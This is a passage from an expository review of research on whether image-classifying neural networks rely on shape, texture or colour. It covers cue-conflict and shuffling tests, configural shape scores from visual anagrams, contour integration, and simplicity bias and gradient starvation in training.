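Smoothing hurt performance much more in this test than in the one with 16 categories. One likely reason is that texture helps to separate similar classes, since the Chesapeake Bay retriever is among the classes that depend on texture most. With the 16 categories, a network can confuse two breeds and still correctly answer "dog". Another likely reason is that the researchers selected most of the 800 images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the set consists largely of easy cases.

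Some of the damage from shuffling is unrelated to the loss of shape, because cutting an image into tiles creates straight seams that no natural photograph contains. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the seams from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54 per cent, and full shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. With a 4 × 4 grid, the seams reduced it to 81 per cent and full shuffling to 55 per cent. The seams could therefore account for close to half of the loss. The copied seams also break some contours, so the share due to the artificial lines alone is uncertain.

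The researchers acknowledge other limits. Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, and each operation weakens a cue without eliminating it. Some training recipes also include alterations that resemble the test. The modern ResNet-50, for example, trained on photographs with rectangles erased or replaced by pieces of other photographs, so part of its advantage may come from training on images with seams. The scoring rule also affects the results somewhat. The basic ResNet-50 scores 36 per cent after the fine shuffle, instead of 28, when the most probable category counts as the answer whatever its probability.

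### Were the cues weakened equally?

A larger problem is that the experiment compares cues without ensuring that it suppresses them equally. If shuffling destroys most of the shape in an image and filtering removes only some of the texture, shuffling will reduce accuracy more, even in a network that relies on both equally. Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest such an imbalance. On a scale where the original image scores 1, the fine shuffle reduced the shape score to 0.18, while the bilateral filter reduced the texture score only to 0.52. The two scores measure different properties, however, so they can't be compared directly.

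*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to put them on a common scale. Its researchers describe every image by a fixed set of brightness and colour patterns, without using a trained network, and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories. The separability $J$ is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage done by an operation is then

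$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, for instance, the SDI is 0.25, and the fair comparison is with a disruption of shape that also scores 0.25.

They blurred the images to weaken texture, and to disrupt shape they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and leaves no seams. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after distortion, which reverses the ranking of Burgert and colleagues. At one representative setting, ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after distortion.

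This result has weaknesses. Blurring softens contours as well as texture, and bending leaves some shapes recognisable, such as a cat's ears. The index may also exaggerate the damage from bending. It records patterns region by region, so moving a contour a short distance can change the measurements considerably while barely affecting a convolutional network. The researchers also fitted their scale, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 images on which they measured the damage. A scale fitted so closely can make almost any alteration look like a large loss. They limit their conclusion to the operations, networks and images they used, but their experiment does show that the ranking of shape and texture can depend on how the experimenter removes them.

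### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues chose a different remedy, a collection called REFINED-BIAS in which each image contains only one cue. They define texture as a pattern that repeats in patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb. Shape is geometric structure that does not repeat, whether the whole outline or a part. Structures inside the outline also count as shape. For example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangular but differ in their inner structures.

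The collection has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass, are easiest to recognise by shape, and ten, such as cheetah and strawberry, by texture. For the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them to remove any larger structure. They recruited 88 people, 66 for the new images and the 22 mentioned above for the old ones. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures in the new images.

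To avoid a ratio that hides ability, Kim and colleagues score each cue separately. They rank all the labels by the network's output and note the position $r_i$ of the correct one for each of the $N$ images:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose a network sees three outline drawings and ranks the correct labels first, second and tenth. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Another network ranks them first, fiftieth and hundredth and gets 0.34. Both have an accuracy of one in three, but the first ranks the correct labels higher on the drawings it gets wrong. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. A standard ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture, so it has almost no preference, whereas the original test gave it a texture bias of 78 per cent.

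To validate the measure, Kim and colleagues applied it to 32 ResNet-50 networks that had been trained in different ways. One was a baseline, and 19 had training that should encourage the use of shape, for example by distorting textures or mixing photographs together. The other 12 had adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network. The researchers expected these changes, which people can barely see, to favour neither cue.

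As expected, all four kinds of shape-encouraging training raised shape preference significantly on the new measure, and adversarial training did not. The original test showed no significant shift for two of the four kinds, including training on images with misleading textures, but a strong shift towards shape after adversarial training. One adversarially trained network illustrates the problem with ratios, since its preference for shape rose while its ability to recognise outlines fell. Its shape bias in the original test was 74 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the baseline, but its sensitivity to outline drawings was 0.43, compared with the baseline's 0.56.

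Kim and colleagues also applied the method of Burgert and colleagues to these networks. It detected no significant shift towards shape after training with distorted textures or after contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered versions of a photograph similar activations. After training designed to strengthen shape, it indicated a shift towards texture instead. Kim and colleagues say that the method does not fully account for fine texture and depends on ratios. The criticism about ratios is only partly fair, since Burgert and colleagues report the original accuracies along with the shares retained. Burgert and colleagues set out to measure reliance, so to make this comparison, Kim and colleagues had to convert the results into a preference.

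The validation depends on its expectations being correct. Adversarial training could plausibly alter the use of texture, because a network that learns to withstand small pixel changes may learn to ignore fine detail. The result also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the validation with classes that neither cue clearly identifies, the four expected shifts towards shape were no longer significant. Since the shape images and the texture images show different classes, a network may also score higher on one set because it recognises those objects better.

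White outlines on black also look nothing like ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified 46 per cent of them on average, compared with 4 per cent for shapes in the conflict images, but an unfamiliar format can still lower a score considerably. Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) show how large this effect can be in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*. They trained separate networks to label every pixel of a street scene, using images reduced to particular cues. A convolutional network trained only on contours reached an average overlap of 13 per cent with the correct regions on photographs, but 56 per cent when they converted the test photographs to contours too.

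Mütze and colleagues also measured how much a network can learn from shape or texture without the other. On real street photographs, networks trained on shape with colour reached 42 per cent and those trained on texture with colour reached 20 per cent. In a driving simulator, where a few distinctive textures cover most surfaces, the scores were closer, at 61 and 57 per cent. They conclude that neither cue clearly dominates. However, a network trained on intact photographs need not use the cues in the same proportions.

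### Texture or local shape?

The dispute is partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global object shape, and by their definition many bottles side by side form a texture. If a network recognises a bottle neck in such an image, their test counts the answer as texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would call the feature local shape. The two groups' results on global shape are compatible. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle, as expected of a network that depends mainly on local information. People kept 97 per cent, so this test gives no evidence that people depend more on global shape than the network does.

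The fine shuffle is harder to interpret. Its 37-pixel tiles are slightly wider than the largest BagNet's 33-pixel patches, but the cuts fall at fixed places and most patches straddle one. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a tile at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so about 2 per cent of these patches stay intact. The share is about 32 per cent for 17-pixel patches and about 61 per cent for 9-pixel patches. The shuffle therefore preserves fine patterns such as fur but destroys many contours and parts much smaller than a tile.

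The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy under this shuffle, less than would be expected if it recognised objects mainly by fine patterns. Seams explain some of the loss, but the rest suggests that the network needs structure some tens of pixels across, which could be an ear, a wheel rim or a coarse texture such as a row of bottles. Kim and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to texture and shape, while the largest BagNet, a network limited to small patches, has a texture sensitivity of 0.80 and a shape sensitivity of only 0.24.

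The narrow form of the original claim has held up. Standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually favour the texture category in style-transfer images, whether researchers use the short or long list of labels and whether they compare answers or activations. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that this bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", so Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that it is not inherent contradicts a later simplification more than the original paper.

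The conflict test measures which of two competing cues a network prefers, not how much it relies on either, so it does not establish that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". Tests that do measure reliance give opposite rankings for the same architecture. ResNet-50 loses more accuracy when shuffling tiles disrupts shape than when smoothing surfaces removes texture, but it also loses more when blurring removes texture than when bending distorts shape.

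## Can networks recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts?

A network with a high shape bias may still be unable to tell an intact animal from a jumble of its parts. A single part, such as an ear, may be enough for the network to classify the animal by shape, and its shape bias score also rises when it merely uses texture less.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the score is ambiguous for this reason. They tested ordinary networks on the conflict images of Tartaglini and colleagues, which have no background texture. They report that shape bias rose about as much as it does on the standard images when networks are trained on stylised photographs, even though neither the networks nor the objects' outlines had changed.

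Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, examined which parts of an image a ResNet-50 uses after training on stylised images. They estimated how strongly each pixel affects the output, and in pictures of an owl the pixels with the most effect clustered around an eye. They suggest that an eye stays recognisable in many styles, so a network can learn to withstand changes of texture by relying on small parts such as eyes. Pixel estimates for a few images can only illustrate that explanation, but they also tested it directly.

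### Cut silhouettes and scrambled photographs

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut animal silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This changed the arrangement of the parts, putting a bear's front legs under its rump, but kept most of the local contours. People recognised fewer of the altered animals, whereas the networks' accuracy hardly changed. In YFile, York University's news publication, Elder warned that this difference could be dangerous in real applications.

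The test can miss some sensitivity to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip has no effect on a symmetric shape, such as a frog viewed from above, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Each half also keeps its own internal arrangement, so the bear's head is still attached to its shoulders. A network that labels the altered bear correctly does not need the relation between the two halves, but it may still use the arrangement within one of them.

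Wen and colleagues scrambled photographs instead. For each of 2,400 ImageNet images they synthesised two versions that preserve the summary $G$ of a VGG network's activations but not the positions of the parts. The network's task is to pick the original out of the three. If $F_i$ is the network's final list of activations for image $i$, its choice is the image with the largest average distance from the other two:

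$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(1 - \cos(F_i, F_j)\big)$$

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 32 human subjects, who viewed each set for 800 milliseconds, were right in 85.5 per cent of trials, and an ordinary ResNet-50 in 69.4 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images had the highest shape bias of all the models tested but scored 52.6 per cent on this task. A network trained on ordinary photographs with some stylised ones added reached 73.3 per cent, so training on stylised images does not always lower the score.

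The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled images into separate classes. Its score on the test rose to 98.6 per cent, but it classified only 25 per cent of stylised photographs correctly, about the same as the ordinary network. Adding stylised images to this training raised that figure to 52 per cent and left the test score unchanged. A network can therefore become more sensitive to arrangement without becoming more resistant to changes of texture, and vice versa.

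However, the original is the only real photograph in each set, so a network could find it by the traces that synthesis leaves in the other two images. The network also doesn't have to recognise the object. A masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored 93.7 per cent, better than people, while a supervised transformer of the same size scored 54.8 per cent. Wen and colleagues could also read the position of each patch much more easily from the autoencoder's late activations than from the supervised transformer's. The autoencoder evidently retains information about where things are, but that doesn't show that it identifies an owl by the arrangement of the owl's parts.

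### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that does require recognition. They made pairs of images in which the same 16 square pieces form two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. Their method comes from earlier work on optical illusions. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it, guided by a written description.

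At each step the model makes two predictions. One is for the unfinished image $z$ as it stands, with the description of a wolf in black paint on a grey background. For the other, the program rearranges the 16 pieces and supplies the description of an elephant. It then returns the pieces of the second prediction to their original places and adds the two together:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\big)$$

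Here $\Pi$ is the rearrangement and $\Pi^{-1}$ reverses it. Removing this combined noise brings the image closer to a wolf in one arrangement and closer to an elephant in the other. The finished image is 256 pixels wide, so each piece is 64 pixels wide.

The test has 72 pairs and nine categories: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network $f$ gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. With $N$ pairs, images $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ and correct labels $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$, the configural shape score is

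$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both labels are right and 0 otherwise. A network that guesses at random gets each image right one time in nine and both right one time in 81, or 1.2 per cent. A network that uses only the pieces, regardless of where they are, must give both images the same label. It could still name half of the individual images correctly, but its score would be zero.

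The two images do not quite match when they reach the network, because Doshi and colleagues crop each one to its central 224 × 224 pixels. The discarded border comes from different pieces in the two arrangements.

### Results for 86 networks

| | Configural shape score (%) | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 23.6 | 17 |
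| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 61.1 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 77.8 | 56 |

ViT stands for vision transformer. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned from captioned images. The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as high as human observers, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds and chose among nine icons.

The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP ViT-B/16 have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4 and 75.0 per cent), but SigLIP named both animals in more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to this ability. The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because the two networks were also trained on different images.

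Joining the pieces in a new order creates new contours at the seams, and a network might recognise the animal from these contours without combining distant parts. The BagNets control for this because their small patches can straddle a seam. They named both animals in two pairs with 9-pixel patches, one pair with 17-pixel patches and four pairs with 33-pixel patches. These results rule out very local solutions, but a network could still succeed by recognising a face that spans two or three neighbouring pieces, without using the rest of the body.

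Doshi and colleagues also tested networks whose shape bias had been raised by training on stylised images, by adversarial training, or by sparse activation, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Their configural shape scores rose slightly or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and configural shape score is 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other.

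The configural shape score also predicted several other results better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and of 0.76 with the use of the object instead of the background, compared with 0.32. These correlations do not show that greater sensitivity to the arrangement of parts causes the other strengths, because large modern networks tend to do well on many tests.

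The images are black paint on grey, and this unphotographic style alone could lower a network's score. Even low-scoring networks could often recognise one animal of a pair, so the style does not explain their failure to name both. Scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated at 0.99 with the original scores, so the number of pairs is not a serious problem either. The results are still limited to nine animals in a single style.

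### Where networks combine the pieces

In each block of a vision transformer, patches exchange information through attention. An experimenter can disable some of these exchanges in a trained network and see what it can no longer do. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one block at a time, they let each patch draw information only from patches within one or two positions on the grid, or only from patches further away. The class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information for the final label, could still draw information from every patch.

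Letting each patch use only its neighbours in a middle block sharply lowered the configural shape score and changed the class token most. The same restriction had less effect in an early or late block. Letting each patch use only distant patches had little effect in any block. The supervised ViT-B/16 was less affected by the loss of distant information, as expected of a network that uses it less.

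Doshi and colleagues conclude that exchanges between patches more than two steps apart are necessary and sufficient for the score. But at most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, so the first restriction removes at least 243 sources of information and the second at most 13. Part of the difference in their effects may come from the amount of information removed rather than the distance it travels. "Long-range" also begins at about 42 pixels here, less than the width of one puzzle piece. The evidence that the middle blocks matter most is stronger, because the researchers applied the same restriction at every depth. Further tests on four sizes of DINOv2, with the restriction in many blocks at once, also showed the greatest loss around the middle.

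To include convolutional networks, the researchers compared activations for three kinds of image pairs: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming the same animal, and different pieces forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images with the same pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the midpoint, activations for images of the same animal began to resemble each other, and by the last layers shared pieces no longer affected the similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected the similarity more than the animal did, all the way to the output.

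The way a transformer represents position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each place in the grid, scored about 24 per cent. Versions with rotary encoding, which makes the exchange of information between two patches depend on their relative positions, scored about 51 per cent. Both kinds were trained on class labels. If their training was otherwise the same, this is evidence that a network can learn to use arrangement without captions or self-supervision. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-scoring networks preserve the spatial relations between patches into their deeper layers.

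### Joining broken outlines

To use the outline of a partly hidden object, a viewer must first join its visible pieces, a process psychologists call contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this with 48 everyday objects from 12 categories. They replaced each outline with separate fragments, either short line segments that follow the contour or dots, which have no direction, and varied the number of fragments from 12 to 100 per cent of the maximum. Fifty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

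People identified about half of the objects with only 35 per cent of the fragments present. Most networks, with their ordinary ImageNet labels, barely exceeded the guessing rate of 8.3 per cent. The researchers then trained a new linear output layer for the networks on 120 fragmented images at each level. With all the fragments present, the fitted curves give accuracies of roughly 80 per cent for people, 45 per cent for networks with the new layer and 15 per cent for networks without it. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without this extra training.

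Across 1,038 networks, accuracy on this task correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images and at only 0.33 with the computation per image. People and networks both did better with line segments than with dots, which suggests that both used the direction of the fragments to link them. This advantage was larger in networks trained on more images. The researchers infer that networks learn contour integration from data and don't need special wiring for it, although the largest training sets also differ from the smaller ones in content.

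Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small ResNet-18 networks on both fragmented and ordinary images. This raised their shape bias above that of the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images and slightly reduced their accuracy on colour photographs. But joining neighbouring fragments into a contour is a more local task than relating an animal's head to its tail, so this result doesn't show that the networks learned to use the arrangement of parts.

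### Outlines designed for a network

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, searched for outlines that a network would classify with confidence. They described a closed curve as a sum of simple waves, drew the enclosed shape on a black background and adjusted the waves step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With more than 20 waves, this worked for at least about 90 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each of seven networks, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50's confidence in "ice bear" rose from 1 per cent for a simple curve to 99 per cent for a detailed one.

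A network can therefore label a silhouette confidently even if it doesn't resemble the whole object. The shape for "tench" looks like a fish, but the one for "golden retriever" looks fairly abstract, with contours like those of ears and paws. Because the search keeps whatever raises the score, it may find contours that the network responds to in almost any arrangement.

Wang and colleagues used the same curves as masks on photographs, and the results fit this reading. ResNet-50 recognised a candle from the 1.7 per cent of the image that contained the flame and wick. When a mask hid the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, the label changed to "hammerhead", although 74 per cent of the image remained visible. These are selected examples, and the masks were designed to find the network's weakest points.

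Recent studies have also tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya, 2026) compared 45 vision models with published human data on silhouettes and on the grouping of similar marks. Several closed commercial models agreed with people less than their accuracy on standard benchmarks would suggest. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can recognise animals whose shape is visible only in the arrangement of smaller elements. GLM-5V-Turbo had the best overall score, 29.7 per cent, while GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 22.3 per cent. GLM-5V-Turbo recognised 88 per cent of animals drawn in sparse black-and-white contours, but in six other families of images no model reached 20 per cent.

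## Why do networks settle on the easiest predictive cue?

A network that already classifies an animal correctly from its fur or an ear gains little by also learning how the body parts are arranged. This explains why training can leave a cue unused, but not which cue the network learns first. That question is hard to study with photographs, because researchers rarely know how well each cue predicts the label or how hard it is to extract. Much of the evidence therefore comes from artificial data, in which the experimenter controls both.

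### One simple feature among many complex ones

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs, and they built data whose features differ in that number. Each example in their main dataset is a list of 50 numbers. The first number lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands, or slabs, that alternate between the two classes. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to determine the label. A random rotation then mixes the numbers, so the network cannot find the simple feature at a fixed input.

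They also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck. The digit is the simple feature, and the vehicle is the complex one.

To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers scramble one group of features at a time, replacing each feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The values stay realistic but carry no information about the label. The researchers then score how well the network's outputs separate the classes. A score of 1 means that every example of one class gets a higher output than every example of the other, and guessing would score 0.5.

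Scrambling the one simple feature lowered the score to 0.50, while scrambling all 49 complex features at once left it at 1.00. The scores were the same with 249 complex features. Scrambling the complex features also left the size of the outputs unchanged, so the networks were just as confident when 49 features contradicted the simple one as when they agreed with it. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, showed the same pattern on MNIST-CIFAR, where scrambling the vehicles had no effect.

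The same kinds of network could learn the complex features when the simple feature was removed. They reached 100 per cent accuracy from the slabs with the same number of examples, and a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the complex ones, so a network lost no accuracy by using only that feature. Shah and colleagues then made it less reliable by moving 10 per cent of the examples into a zone where it gives no information, which limits it to 95 per cent accuracy. They also added seven-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The networks still reached only about 95 per cent on test data. Scrambling all the perfect features did not change that figure, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to 50 per cent. Searching over learning rates and other training settings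 did not help, and in the researchers' other tests ensembles of independently trained networks also relied only on the simplest feature.

Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98 and 99.9 per cent. The networks had evidently fitted most of the training examples that could not be classified from the noisy feature, but this did not carry over to new examples. They seem to have memorised those training examples instead of learning the slabs.

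### A proof for a small network

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Each example has $d$ numbers. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the class. The second has three slabs, with 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The rest are random noise. Training adjusts only the weights between the inputs and the hidden layer, starting from small random values. The theorem requires at least on the order of $d^2$ examples.

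After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Its weights on the simple input are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-slab input, which have hardly changed from their starting values.

The first training step gives an idea of why. The noise then largely determines which examples activate a hidden unit. Among those examples, the simple input is positive in one class and negative in the other, so every example pushes that input's weight in the same direction. Examples push the slab input's weight up where that input is 1 and down where it is −1, and these pushes cancel because both values belong to the same class. To use the slabs, the network needs units that respond to only one side of the slab input's range, and the average error signal at the start does little to create them.

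The theorem does not cover deeper networks or longer training. It also assumes a loss whose gradient for an example falls to zero once the network classifies that example correctly by a sufficient margin. Most image classifiers train with a loss whose gradient never quite reaches zero, so whether they learn the hard feature depends on how fast the gradient shrinks.

### How an easy feature uses up the training signal

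This weakening of the signal is called *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which suggested that training concentrates on frequent features and so misses rare but informative ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a theory for the logistic loss, the two-class form of the loss that image classifiers commonly use.

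Let $m$ be the margin of an example, which is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, −1 or 1. It is positive if the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss for the example, and the strength with which it pulls on the weights, are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, the margin $m$ is about 0 and the strength is 0.5. The strength drops to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Suppose that 100 photographs of cats and dogs differ in both colour and outline, and that the network has reached a margin of 4 on all of them using colour alone. Their combined strength has then fallen from 50 to less than 2. The strength scales the signal to every weight, including the weights that could have learned the outline. The photographs therefore have almost no further influence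 on training, even though the outline would still be useful.

In a small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, more training did not bring in the hard feature, although in principle it could have, because the pull towards that feature never reaches zero. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift allowed a straight line to separate the groups, the network used the horizontal axis almost exclusively and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

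Their theorem describes the outcome of training for two features that occur together in the same examples. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature, meaning how much the outputs change for a given change in the weights along it, and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces the final response to the weak one. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network whose weights barely change during training, so that its output is a linear function of those weights. Unlike ordinary image classifiers, such a network does not develop new features as it trains.

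### Penalising large outputs

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. For an example with output $\hat y$, and therefore $\hat y^2 = m^2$, the loss becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\hat y^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss now has its minimum where $1/(1+e^m) = \lambda m$, which for $\lambda = 0.1$ is a margin of about 1.6. Beyond that point, the network can no longer reduce the loss by growing more confident in the easy feature. In the linearised theory, the penalty also removes the coupling through which a strong feature holds back a weak one.

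| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | With output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| Hair colour, worst-served group | 40.4 | 83.2 |
| Hair colour, all faces | 94.6 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 30.1 | 67.7 |

The coloured digits come from MNIST, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. Its colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. Networks trained on greyscale digits cannot rely on colour, and they reached 73.0 per cent accuracy.

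The penalised network still learned colour. On blank images containing only the reversed colour cue, it was right 9.4 per cent of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in these answers, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

These results are less general than they appear in the table. For the coloured digits, the researchers tuned the settings on the test condition itself, which is customary for this task but, they say, not valid in general. For hair colour, they used a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune. The coloured digits are also a weak demonstration of simplicity bias, because colour is both the easier cue and the better predictor in training. A classifier that used both cues optimally would also follow colour whenever they disagreed.

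Gradient starvation can help when the easy feature remains reliable after training, because neglecting the other features protects the network from fitting accidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows gives the right moves, but a network that has learned to do so gets no further signal to learn chess.

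### Shape, texture and colour under control

The slab and digit experiments show that a simple feature can crowd out a complex one, but not which visual cues are simple for a network. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They set how closely each cue predicted the label, then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the images.

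When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, a linear decoder recovered colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet and shape much less well. When shape and texture were the two predictive cues, shape was easier to decode. The cue that was harder to decode sometimes became less decodable than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In ResNet-50, too, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture.

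The order also matched how easily each cue could be decoded from untrained networks, with colour the easiest, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that training favours cues that are already easy to decode. Three cues can be ranked in only six ways, so the match could be a coincidence, but a further experiment supports their explanation.

This experiment used lists of 32 binary digits instead of images. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one. The hard feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, while the researchers varied how often the easy one did. A small network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was uninformative, but had switched to the easy one by the point where it agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time. As in the experiment with the noisy simple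 feature, the network used the easier feature even though the harder one would have made it more accurate.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied both properties in synthetic data. They also found changes to more natural images that made an unreliable cue more available and so increased the networks' dependence on it.

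The order that Hermann and Lampinen found differs from the texture preference of ImageNet-trained networks in the cue-conflict test. Their experiment measures decodability and the cue-conflict test measures preference, but the difference between the images probably matters more. In the controlled set, every triangle has the same outline apart from its rotation, so a few contours identify it. In ImageNet, a cat's outline changes with its pose and the camera's angle, while its fur looks much the same. The controlled textures were also fine patterns confined to one object, whereas the textures in cue-conflict images fill the frame. So neither shape nor texture is the easier cue in general, and a network that follows the more available cue could favour shape in one dataset and texture in the other. Hermann and Lampinen did not test this explanation directly.

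### How common each solution is

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave networks up to four equally valid cues at once. In their training images of simple figures, colour, shape, size and orientation all changed together, so any one of them was enough to determine which of three classes an image belonged to. In the test images the cues varied independently. If a network gave a small blue triangle the label that blue images had in training, it had used colour.

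A plain fully connected network, a small convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer all relied on colour, which close to 100 per cent of their answers followed. For the fully connected network and the transformer, answers matched each of the other three cues 33 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Ten different random starts gave nearly the same result. When the researchers removed colour from the valid cues, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. These three cues did not fully account for the answers, so the networks probably also used one that the researchers had not labelled.

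To explain the order of preference, Scimeca and colleagues studied parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. They trained the ResNet to use one cue, then moved its weights a random distance and retrained it on images in which all cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even when their weights had been moved far. Those that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour more often the farther their weights were moved. The settings that lead to a colour solution therefore seem to occupy a much larger region than those for the other cues, which would make training from a random start more likely to end in a colour solution.

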